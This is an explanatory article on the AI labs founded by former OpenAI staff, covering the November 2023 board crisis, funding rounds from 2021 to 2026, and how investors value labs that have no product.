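# New AI labs founded by former OpenAI staff: how they raise money, and how researchers' moves shape competition

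## OpenAI, the labs its former staff founded, and the terms used here

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and Microsoft became its largest backer. Since the end of 2020, some senior staff have left OpenAI to found their own AI companies. Several of these companies have raised hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, some before they had anything to sell.

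A spin-out is a company founded by people who left an existing firm in the same field, and the parent lab is the firm they left. The press uses a newer word, neolab, for a research-first AI company that raises very large sums before it has a product or much revenue. Many neolabs are spin-outs, but a spin-out stops being a neolab once it has a real business. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, is a company whose best general-purpose AI model is among the few strongest in the world at the time.

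### What a frontier lab does

The work starts with pre-training, in which engineers gather an enormous body of text, code and images and train a neural network to predict each piece from what came before it. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch of predictions, the training software shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. Pre-training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant.

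Post-training makes the model useful. Staff train it on examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem. They score the attempts, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Outsiders see little of the research experiments that surround both stages. No lab can afford to try every idea at full size, so researchers train many small models, measure how performance changes with scale, and rely on the extrapolation when they plan the large run. Answering customers' questions with a finished model also takes chip time, and that cost grows with use, whereas a training run ends.

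A lab trains, tests and runs its models on one stock of compute (computing power, mostly AI chips in data centres), so chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training the next model. Good researchers are also scarce, because labs publish little of what makes a large training run succeed, such as which data to mix in, which early warning signs matter and which small-scale results will hold up. People learn this mostly by doing it at one of the few companies with enough chips.

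OpenAI ran into the compute problem early. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from a spring 2026 trial in Oakland, in which Musk accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Sutskever testified that the turning point came in August 2017, when an OpenAI program beat an elite human player at a video game. The founders concluded that further progress required a far bigger computer and began discussing for-profit structures that could pay for one. Sutskever told the court, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

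Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and so had to divert scarce computing resources from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported.

### Shares, in one small example

A new lab has no revenue to buy compute with, so it sells shares. Its first substantial sale to outside investors is called the seed round. Suppose three founders own all 8 million shares of a new company, and an investor pays $20 million for 2 million newly issued shares, or $10 a share. The company now has 10 million shares, so at $10 each, the whole company is valued at $100 million. This figure, which includes the money just invested, is called the post-money valuation. It is extrapolated from the $20 million that one investor paid for a fifth of the company.

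The founders' stake has fallen from 100% to 80%. This is called dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares and existing owners hold a smaller percentage as a result. Dilution doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer, and the founders' 80% is worth $80 million on paper.

Now the company hires an engineer and promises her 100,000 new shares, which dilute everyone else a little further. She will receive 25,000 at the end of each year for four years, a schedule called vesting. If she leaves after one year, she keeps 25,000 shares and forfeits 75,000. Leaving would cost her $750,000 at the seed price, or $3.75 million if a later round has by then priced the shares at $50.

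### The labs and their founders

The main labs that former OpenAI staff have founded are these, in order:

| Lab | Founded | Founder from OpenAI | Former role there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research |
| | | Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist |
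| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | Liam Fedus | Vice-president of research, post-training |
| Core Automation | 2026 | Jerry Tworek | Vice-president of research |

The Amodeis, who are brother and sister, left in December 2020, according to Fortune (2023). The group that formed Anthropic included seven former OpenAI leaders, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's company xAI, founded in 2023, only partly fits this list because Musk co-founded OpenAI, funded it and sat on its board until early 2018, but was never on its research staff.

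### November 2023

Sutskever and Murati each played a central part in the five-day crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly everyone at the company threatened to leave. Both founded their labs afterward.

The crisis was possible because the nonprofit's board controlled all of OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary, and its independent directors held no shares. Three of the six board members were insiders: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the chairman and president; and Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. At the request of other directors, Sutskever had prepared a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Piedmont Exedra reported that the board relied partly on it when four directors voted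 to remove Altman on Friday 17 November, with none against.

OpenAI (2023) announced that day that the board had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati became interim chief executive. The other directors removed Brockman as chairman and as a board member but kept him in his job at the company, contrary to some reports of the 2026 trial that the board fired him. He resigned that evening, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned too.

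Brockman testified that he expected to start a new AI company with Altman, and that he and the others who had quit began planning it, according to the trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Venture investors reportedly showed interest.

Microsoft acted to prevent this. By Saturday, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a subsidiary that could house the departing team. "I didn't want them to create a separate company," he testified (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). He also didn't want recruiters to hire the employees away one by one. The subsidiary was also to buy out the OpenAI shares of anyone who joined, at a cost of roughly $25 billion. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) attributes that estimate to one of the co-founders, while The American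 Bazaar attributes it to Microsoft. The estimate averages about $32 million for each of the roughly 770 people OpenAI then employed, though their actual holdings were surely very unequal. It reflects what staff would have wanted in compensation for their shares rather than what their work was worth to Microsoft.

On Sunday the board refused to take Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. The staff letter followed on Monday. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes the signatories as saying they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, which they said had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).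 One of them was Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Rivals were trying to hire the researchers, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce offered to match their salaries. Even so, a person with direct knowledge of the talks told The Irish Times that the board was ready to find out whether staff would really leave.

On Tuesday, Altman and Microsoft's executives texted about who should sit on a new board. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* recounts that by that evening he had proposed Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. OpenAI settled on those three. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

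Two of the directors who had voted to remove Altman have since explained under oath why they gave way. Sutskever said he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Toner testified, as Luciano-Adams reported it, that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, and so strengthened Altman's position. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not make employees stay.

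### The forecast, and what the episode leaves open

On Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether Altman and Brockman would start a new AI company, or join a competitor to OpenAI, before 2025. A copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company*, could resolve Yes only if both men were co-founders or employees of the same company, other than OpenAI, and that company aimed to train foundation models (large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT). Under that wording, taking up the jobs at Microsoft would arguably have counted.

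They did not take them up, and Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023) resolved No, with 133 forecasters and a final probability of 0.1%. That probability is weak evidence of how likely a spin-out looked during the crisis, because both men had been back at OpenAI for more than a year when the question closed. Judging by Brockman's testimony and how quickly Microsoft's lawyers acted, the people closest to events took the possibility seriously.

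The episode is good evidence that a frontier lab's staff are an asset the lab does not own. The board kept legal control, the company's name and its contracts, but these gave it almost no bargaining power once 97% of employees had signed a threat to quit.

The letter is weaker evidence that the staff would have gone. Employees were then in the middle of a tender offer, an organised sale in which outside investors buy shares from staff, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" without Altman, so those who signed had a large financial reason to want him back. They had much less reason to want to work at Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), retelling a Business Insider report, describes current and former employees as averse to the move, partly because of company culture and partly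 because of the money they stood to lose. Altman afterwards wrote to the company that "we didn't lose a single employee", in a message published in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. This is true only if people who left and came back are not counted, since he thanks Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry for rejoining in the same message.

The employees were threatening to join Microsoft, not to found a lab from nothing. Microsoft had its own data centres and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so researchers who moved there would have had chips to use and could have kept building on much of their earlier work. People who leave to start an independent company have neither advantage. They also leave in small groups, and losing twenty or thirty people may harm a parent lab far less than losing 747 would.

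The crisis produced no new lab, so we cannot tell from it how one would have fared. Sutskever's departure in May 2024 was a more ordinary case. On 19 June, he announced Safe Superintelligence with two co-founders (Fortune, 2024). Murati followed with Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025.

Press coverage of cases like these often conflates whether a new lab can raise a large sum with whether it can then compete at the frontier. Raising the money depends on what investors believe about the founders, and the outcome is known once a funding round closes. To compete, the lab has to turn the money into compute, keep its researchers while richer companies bid for them, and train a model that ranks with the strongest, all while its parent lab keeps advancing. A valuation of many billions of dollars shows that investors are betting on the lab's ability to compete, but doesn't show that they are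 right.

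## Who has raised how much, from 2021 to 2026

Former OpenAI staff founded the first eight labs in the table below. Seven closed a first large round within about nine months of starting, with no product to sell. The eighth was only in talks to raise its first large round.

A funding round closes when the investors have signed and paid. Reporters often learn the terms earlier from someone close to the negotiation, when the terms can still change or the deal can collapse. Valuations also need care because some reports give the pre-money figure, which excludes the new investment. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that the company raised close to $2 billion at a $10 billion pre-money valuation. Other outlets gave the post-money figure of $12 billion for the same deal.

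In the table, "pre" marks a pre-money valuation and a dash marks a missing figure. The eight labs from Flapping Airplanes down are included for comparison, although Recursive Superintelligence also has former OpenAI researchers among its founders.

| Lab | Founders' former employer and role | Age in months | Amount | Valuation | Product at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI, vice-president of research | Under 5 | $124 million | – | None | Closed, May 2021 |
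| | | Under 16 | $580 million | – | None | Closed, April 2022 |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI, chief scientist | 3 | $1 billion | $5 billion | None | Closed, September 2024 |
| | | 9 | – | $30 billion | None | Closed, March 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI, chief technology officer | 5 | $2 billion | $12 billion | None | Closed, July 2025 |
| | | 9 | Up to $5 billion | $50 billion | Tinker | Talks, November 2025; did not close |
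| | | 19 | $5–6 billion | $40 billion pre | Tinker, open-weight models | Talks, September 2026 |
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI, vice-president of research | Under 9 | $300 million | – | None | Closed, September 2025 |
| Isara | OpenAI, safety researcher | 9 | $94 million | $650 million | None | Closed, about March 2026 |
| Core Automation | OpenAI, vice-president of research | Under 5 | $100 million | $1 billion | None | Closed by May 2026 |
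| | | Under 5 | $300–500 million | $4 billion | None | Talks, May 2026 |
| Miles Wang's company | OpenAI, researcher | 0 | $200 million | $2 billion | None | Talks, July 2026; Wang disputed the figures |
| Warp Sciences | OpenAI, head of science unit | About 6 | $215 million | $865 million | None | Closed, October 2026 |
| Flapping Airplanes | No senior post at a leading lab | A few | $180 million | $1.5 billion | None | Closed, January 2026 |
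| | | About 12 | $1 billion | $6 billion | None | Closed, October 2026 |
| Humans& | Anthropic, xAI and Google, researchers | – | $480 million | $4.48 billion | None | Closed, January 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind, scientist | – | $1 billion | $4 billion pre | None | Talks, February 2026 |
| AMI Labs | Meta, chief AI scientist | – | $1 billion | – | None | Closed, March 2026 |
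| Recursive Superintelligence | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Salesforce, researchers | 4 | At least $500 million | $4 billion pre | None | Closed, 2026 |
| Elorian | Google DeepMind, researcher | – | $55 million | $300 million | None | Closed, April 2026 |
| Mirendil | Google DeepMind, team co-lead; Anthropic, engineer | At launch | $200 million | $1 billion | None | Closed, June 2026 |
| | | 5 from launch | $1 billion | – | Research platform, no disclosed revenue | Closed, November 2026 |
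| Discovery Loop | Google, chief scientist | 3 | $1.2 billion | – | None | Closed, December 2026 |

### The labs from OpenAI

Anthropic announced funding rounds of $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. Each was led by a wealthy individual, the first by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the second by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Those rounds now look modest next to the figure attached to Anthropic's initial public offering, its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, which was $81.3 billion by November 2026, according to *Anthropic’s $81.3B IPO* (Dominguez and Tottman, 2026).

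Sutskever and Murati raised much more in their first rounds. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion three months after its launch. Six months later, when the lab had about 20 employees and no revenue, the investment firm Greenoaks Capital led a round that valued it at $30 billion. Murati's Thinking Machines raised $2 billion, almost three times Anthropic's first two rounds combined. When news that she was seeking the money came out in April 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that it was not yet clear what Thinking Machines did and that the company would not confirm the report. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, which closed within three months.

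No other lab founded by former OpenAI staff has closed a first round near that size. Periodic Labs, which applies AI to physics and chemistry, raised $300 million. Isara, which builds software to coordinate thousands of AI agents, raised $94 million nine months after two 23-year-olds founded it. One of them, Eddie Zhang, had been a safety researcher at OpenAI, and OpenAI invested, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI backs a nine-month-old startup building swarms of AI agents*. At that point, Isara had demonstrated a group of about 2,000 agents forecasting the price of gold.

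Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former chief product officer, was running its science unit when he left in April 2026. In August he was seeking a valuation of at least $750 million for a new company, Sunil (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation*. Warp Sciences launched in October with $215 million at a valuation of $865 million including that money (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*), or $650 million without it. Weil beat his reported target only if that target also included the new money.

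Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years and launched Core Automation, which he presented as an attempt to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The only funding it is known to have closed is $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, from investors that reportedly included Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel. In May 2026 it was still in early discussions to raise a further $300 million to $500 million at a target valuation of about $4 billion. Sacra's *Core Automation* gives that target as the company's "most recent reported valuation", and The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise* says in its headline that Core Automation "quadruples valuation in weeks", though investors are not known to have paid that price.

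Even less is certain about Miles Wang's company. Wang left Harvard for OpenAI in March 2024 and worked on its reinforcement-learning team. In July 2026, TechCrunch reported that he was in talks to raise about $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a still-unnamed drug-discovery company, and that several colleagues planned to follow him. According to Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, Wang disputed the funding figures and the description of the company but offered no corrections.

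### What goes with a larger round

Rank seems to matter most for the largest first rounds. Four labs closed a first round of about $1 billion or more: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, AMI Labs and Discovery Loop. Each had a founder who had been chief scientist or chief technology officer at one of the biggest AI developers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs, and Jeff Dean, who co-founded Google Brain and became Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop. Dean left Google in August 2026 with three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup* (2026). David Silver, a prominent DeepMind scientist, was seeking a seed round of similar size for Ineffable Intelligence in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Former Google DeepMind Scientist Targets $4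 Billion Valuation for New AI Lab*.

Among less senior founders, the amount raised does not consistently follow seniority. Three founders in the table had been vice-presidents of research at OpenAI, and their first rounds were $124 million, $300 million and $100 million. Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026) reported that Elorian, the company of former DeepMind researcher Andrew Dai, raised $55 million, which fits a ranking by seniority. But Humans& raised $480 million, according to the training company AI CERTs, without a founder of Sutskever's or Dean's rank.

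Flapping Airplanes shows that founders can raise large sums without seniority. Ben and Asher Spector, brothers who had been doctoral students at Stanford, founded it in late 2025 with Aidan Smith. None of the three had run research at a leading lab. They want to train AI with less data and less compute, and have been writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised a $180 million seed round in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, in a round led by the venture firms Index Ventures and Lux Capital at four times the January valuation. The company still had nothing on sale and employed only a couple of dozen people (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*).

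So a founder can raise a billion-dollar round without having held a senior post. The Spectors needed two rounds to do it, though, and their seed was less than a fifth the size of the first round at any of the four labs with a former chief scientist or technology chief. Well-known founders may be able to skip a stage at which others have to show progress, but that is a guess, because the comparison includes only one company without such a founder.

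Teams that move together also tend to raise more, but it is hard to say which causes the other, because senior founders find it easier to bring colleagues along and people join more readily when they expect the money to arrive. Murati had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta and other developers by the time she launched. Mirendil, which builds AI agents to do AI research, began with 20 people from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It raised $200 million at launch and $1 billion five months later. Its founders include Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led a DeepMind team, and Harsh Mehta, who had built the first version of Anthropic's internal research platform (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Discovery Loop had 43 people when it announced its $1.2 billion (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*). Anthropic is a counterexample,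 since its founding group included seven former OpenAI leaders but it started with $124 million.

Anthropic raised its first round in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the year plainly matters, since the founders' quality alone would hardly explain the gap between that round and Discovery Loop's. But the year doesn't explain every difference. Among the three vice-presidents, Tworek closed less funding in 2026 than Amodei had in 2021. The table also includes no chief scientist who left to start a lab in 2021, so we can't tell what one would have raised then.

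Funding conditions did not improve steadily. In April 2025 Fortune reported signs that the boom might have peaked. Microsoft had pulled back on some data-centre projects, tariffs had unsettled the markets, and venture firms were struggling to raise money from their own investors. Murati still closed her round. *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Nvidia alone put $189 billion into AI in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since left, and start-ups are preparing for a slowdown. October 2026 prices may be a poor guide to what a founder could get in 2027.

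Some of the difference in funding may come from the field. Warp Sciences only makes and tests variants of promising drug molecules, and Elorian works on understanding images. Both raised far less than Discovery Loop or Mirendil, which aim to automate research itself. Robotics falls somewhere in between. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) describes a $400 million round for a company founded in 2024. Core Automation is an exception, since it also aims to automate research but its only closed round is smaller than Warp's.

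Former OpenAI staff, however, do not visibly raise more than other founders. Of the six closed rounds in the table with a stated size of about $1 billion or more, only two went to labs they founded. The other four, all in 2026, went to labs with other founders. This count excludes Nvidia's separate investment of an undisclosed sum in Thinking Machines in March 2026 and its July plan to invest $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence.

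Much of the variation in valuations comes from how much money the founders sought. Among the closed rounds with figures for both the amount and the valuation, the amounts range from $55 million to $2 billion, a factor of 36. The share of the company that investors received varied much less, from about a tenth at Core Automation and Humans& to a quarter at Warp (counting each valuation as post-money where the press did not specify). A founder who needs $1 billion and will sell only a sixth of the company has to ask for a $6 billion valuation, which is what Flapping Airplanes got. Whether investors agree to such a valuation depends on how they price these companies.

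Nobody seems to have a reliable count of neolab funding by year. The Information, a technology news site, estimated that neolabs had raised more than $10 billion in total by about spring 2026. The Next Web repeats that estimate and adds that investors "poured or discussed" $2.5 billion for five such companies in just over a month, a figure that combines closed rounds with talks. The closed rounds in the table with a stated size add up to $2.3 billion for 2025 and about $6 billion for 2026. Both totals are minimums, because the table's sixteen labs are only part of the field and the 2025 total omits whatever Safe Superintelligence raised that March.

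### The $50 billion round at Thinking Machines

In November 2025, four months after its seed round closed, Thinking Machines was seeking up to $5 billion more. One source put the target valuation at $50 billion or above, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. By then the company had Tinker, a tool for customising open-weight models, but the new valuation would have been about four times the one in July.

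The round did not close on those terms. No one announced this, but later events point to it. A Sacra page that covers a model launch of 5 November 2026 still gave the company's total funding as $2 billion. That total evidently leaves out Nvidia's stake, which Thinking Machines Lab (2026) called "a significant investment" without giving an amount. By September 2026 the company was negotiating again, at a lower price. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, calls the earlier attempt a "failed $50-60B round".

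The first talks coincided with a run of departures. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, three of the six original co-founders left between October 2025 and January 2026, including the chief technology officer. The departures may have made investors hesitate, but investors may also have simply thought $50 billion was too much, and the dates fit either explanation.

Reports of the second attempt show how unreliable leaked figures can be. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported on 3 September 2026 that the company wanted at least $1 billion, at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. It then corrected the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) describes how most other outlets had already repeated the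 first figure, and one published a full analysis of it the day after the correction. The leaked information came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors.

On 6 November 2026, Nikita Statsenko (2026) of the Russian business site RB.RU still described the round as in preparation. If it closes as reported, the post-money valuation will be at least $45 billion. If the 2025 target of $50 billion included the new money, that is not far below it.

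### The attempts that nobody announces

A company that closes a round has good reason to publicise it, since the news attracts recruits, customers and later investors. A founder who fails to raise money has good reason to keep quiet, and so do the firms that declined to invest. If 60 researchers left the leading labs in one year to raise $100 million each and 12 succeeded, those 12 would announce it, while the other 48 would take jobs or start something smaller. Someone following the news would count 12 attempts and 12 successes, even though only one in five attempts had succeeded.

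The table shows that certain kinds of founders can raise money before they have a product, but it gives almost no information about their odds, because it leaves out those who tried and failed. This omission also biases comparisons between founders. If unknown founders usually fail to raise money and famous ones usually succeed, the few unknowns who appear in the news will be exceptional, and rank will look less important than it is. Flapping Airplanes may be one of these exceptions.

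Leaks sometimes reveal what founders are asking for before anyone knows the outcome. Four of the requests described here have a known result. Murati got her $2 billion in 2025, and Weil got a valuation close to the one he wanted. Mirendil was reportedly in talks in September 2026 to raise up to $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, and in November it closed $1 billion without disclosing the valuation. Only the $50 billion round at Thinking Machines failed. Three out of four surely overstates the success rate, though, because terms usually leak only once a negotiation is well advanced, which leaves out founders whom every investor turned down at the first meeting.

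Shrunken rounds are also hard to detect. A founder who asks for $500 million and settles for $100 million can announce the $100 million as a success, and outsiders won't know the difference unless someone leaks the original request. To estimate the real odds, a researcher would have to start with everyone who left the leading labs in a given year, find out which of them sought money and how much, and follow them all, including those who gave up.

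## How investors price a lab that has no product

Investors usually price a company from its sales or profits, but a lab a few months old has neither. They can instead guess what the lab would be worth if it became a giant and how likely that is, then work back to a price worth paying now. Don Butler, managing director of the venture firm Thomvest Ventures, described the 2025 Thinking Machines round in roughly these terms in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025). He told Garfinkle that an investor in Mira Murati's company was "buying an option in the next Meta, the next Google". An option's buyer can lose no more than the purchase price but can gain many times that amount.

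### From a possible success to a price

Suppose an investor puts an amount I into a lab at a post-money valuation of V, and so owns I/V of the company. Later rounds dilute that share by a fraction d, leaving (I/V)·(1−d). If the lab becomes a very large success, worth X, the stake is worth (I/V)·(1−d)·X. If the chance of this is p and, for simplicity, the stake is worthless in every other case, the investor gets back p·(I/V)·(1−d)·X on average.

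Investors want that average to be some multiple M of what they put in, because they are taking a large risk and will wait years for the money. Setting the average equal to M·I and cancelling I gives the highest valuation they should accept:

V = p·X·(1−d)/M

Thinking Machines was valued at $12 billion (V). This example assumes that the lab would be worth $500 billion if it succeeded (X), that later rounds would dilute an early investor's stake by 40% (d = 0.4), and that the investor wants an expected return of three times the investment (M = 3). Four more rounds, each selling 12% of the lab, would cause roughly that much dilution, and tripling an investment over seven years is a return of about 17% a year. The probability of success would then have to be p = (12 × 3)/(500 × 0.6), or 12%. If a successful Thinking Machines would be worth $1 trillion, p would only have to be 6%.

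These inputs are illustrative. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round, did not answer Garfinkle's requests for comment, and investors may well have settled on a price by instinct or by bidding against one another. But the formula shows what anyone paying a given price has to believe about the odds. With the same d and M, the required values of p for some of the valuations in the previous section are:

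| Lab and valuation | X = $500 billion | X = $1 trillion | X = $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes, $6 billion | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Thinking Machines, $12 billion | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Safe Superintelligence, $30 billion | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Thinking Machines' 2025 target, $50 billion | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

To justify paying the price Thinking Machines sought in November 2025, an investor who thought the company could be worth at most $500 billion would have needed to believe it had a 50% chance of reaching that value. Its co-founders had begun to leave by then.

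### What Anthropic's rise changes

In May 2024 a trillion-dollar AI lab still sounded far-fetched. Fortune (2024) quoted one interviewee who put OpenAI's value at "$90 billion or something" and said a tenfold gain would make it about as big as Amazon. By September 2026 Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026).

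V rises in proportion to X, so an investor who increases X from $500 billion to $2 trillion can pay four times as much for a lab without thinking it more likely to succeed. This may partly explain why founders in 2026 could raise sums that nobody offered the Amodeis in 2021.

Anthropic's success is much weaker evidence about p, because it shows only that p is above zero. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" and says venture investors cite them to justify deals. Radical has an interest here, since it holds stakes in Periodic Labs and several other neolabs, and its article ends by inviting founders to get in touch.

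People look to Anthropic as a model because it succeeded, which makes its success weaker evidence of how likely comparable teams are to succeed. Suppose 20 such teams had tried. If each had a 12% chance, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. If each had a 3% chance, at least one would succeed 46% of the time. Knowing that at least one team succeeded therefore favours the 12% figure by only two to one. Knowing that exactly one succeeded would favour the 3% figure, because that result has a 34% chance if each team's chance is 3% and a 21% chance if it is 12%. Nobody knows how many comparable teams there were, for the reasons given in the previous section.

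More than 20 firms turned Anthropic down in its early fundraising, according to Anjney Midha, an Anthropic investor cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A firm that put the chance of success at 5% and declined may have judged the odds correctly, even though Anthropic succeeded. New labs also face stronger competition now. A lab founded in 2021 had to catch up with OpenAI as it was before ChatGPT, while one founded today has to catch up with both OpenAI and Anthropic, given their present revenue and compute. Anthropic's success raised X, but it has probably lowered p for labs founded later.

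Without a product to examine, investors seem to estimate p mostly from the founders. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati raises $2 billion for six-month-old AI startup* attributed Thinking Machines' valuation to Murati's reputation. In *The Virgin Unicorns*, a critical survey of twelve highly valued AI labs, Etzioni found that about four-fifths of the founders held doctorates and concluded that investors "are pricing CVs, not products". He also repeated journalist Derek Thompson's story that an investor called Murati's presentation "the most absurd pitch meeting" because she could not answer questions about what she was building.

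Having run research at OpenAI is real evidence of ability, but it is less clear how well it predicts success in building a company. Etzioni lists three companies whose famous founders raised between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion and disappointed: the headset maker Magic Leap, the video service Quibi and the AI lab Inflection. But he picked them because they failed, so they are no better a guide to p than Anthropic is.

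### Terms that the headline figure hides

A post-money valuation counts every share as if it were worth as much as the newest ones. But venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which come with a liquidation preference. If the company is sold, these investors get their money back before founders and employees receive anything.

Investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines for a sixth of the company. Suppose they have the usual liquidation preference, which lets them recover the sum they invested before other shareholders are paid, and the company later sells for $3 billion. A sixth of that is $500 million, but the preference gives the investors $2 billion and leaves $1 billion for the holders of the other five-sixths. The investors would do better by giving up the preference and taking their sixth only if the company sold for more than $12 billion. An employee's ordinary share is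 therefore worth less than an investor's preferred share, and the $12 billion valuation overstates what the whole company was worth on the day of the deal.

Staged payment can also make a headline misleading. An investor may promise $1 billion but pay only $250 million upfront and the rest when the company meets agreed targets. The company can announce the full billion, though the investor can still withhold most of it if the targets are missed. Etzioni notes that biotech investors commonly pay this way, as scientific results arrive. He argues that neolab investors hand over the capital in one large round, so they have little chance to stop after bad early results. If he is right, neolabs are more likely than biotech companies to receive the full sums they announce, but their investors have more to lose.

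AI start-ups have also begun selling shares at two prices within what is really one round. Louis Lehot, a lawyer who works on such deals, explains the practice in Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*. A lead investor buys in at, say, a $200 million valuation, and three to eight weeks later other investors buy in at $500 million. If the lead investor paid $20 million and the others paid $50 million in total, each sale was for a tenth of the company, and the second diluted the lead's holding to 9%. Together they paid $70 million for 19%, which implies a valuation of about $368 million, but the company announces a valuation of $500 million.

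Lehot writes that good news between the two sales sometimes justifies the increase. That explanation is harder to believe when the sales are only days apart. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports that Starcloud, which wants to put data centres in space, announced it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation without mentioning that its lead investor, Benchmark, had paid for the first part at a $250 million valuation days earlier.

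It is unclear how common this is. Weston Moyer of MVP Ventures told Newcomer that he saw it in about a quarter of recent deals, and six other investors gave similar estimates. A partner at Sequoia, a firm accused of doing it often, called it rare. Lehot cites Carta, a company that keeps start-ups' share records, which counted only 20 such deals over six to twelve months. None of these sources names a lab founded by former OpenAI staff.

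Investors also give up control. In spring 2025, while Murati was still raising the $2 billion, The Information reported, based on documents shown to potential investors, that her board vote would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. With four other directors, she would have five votes to their four, and adding directors would not change the result. Palazzolo wrote in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that this amounted to a veto over accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and setting their pay.

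The founding team's shares were also to carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. The founders would then win any shareholder vote as long as they together owned more than about 1% of the company. They would keep control even after dilution that would cost most founders their majority.

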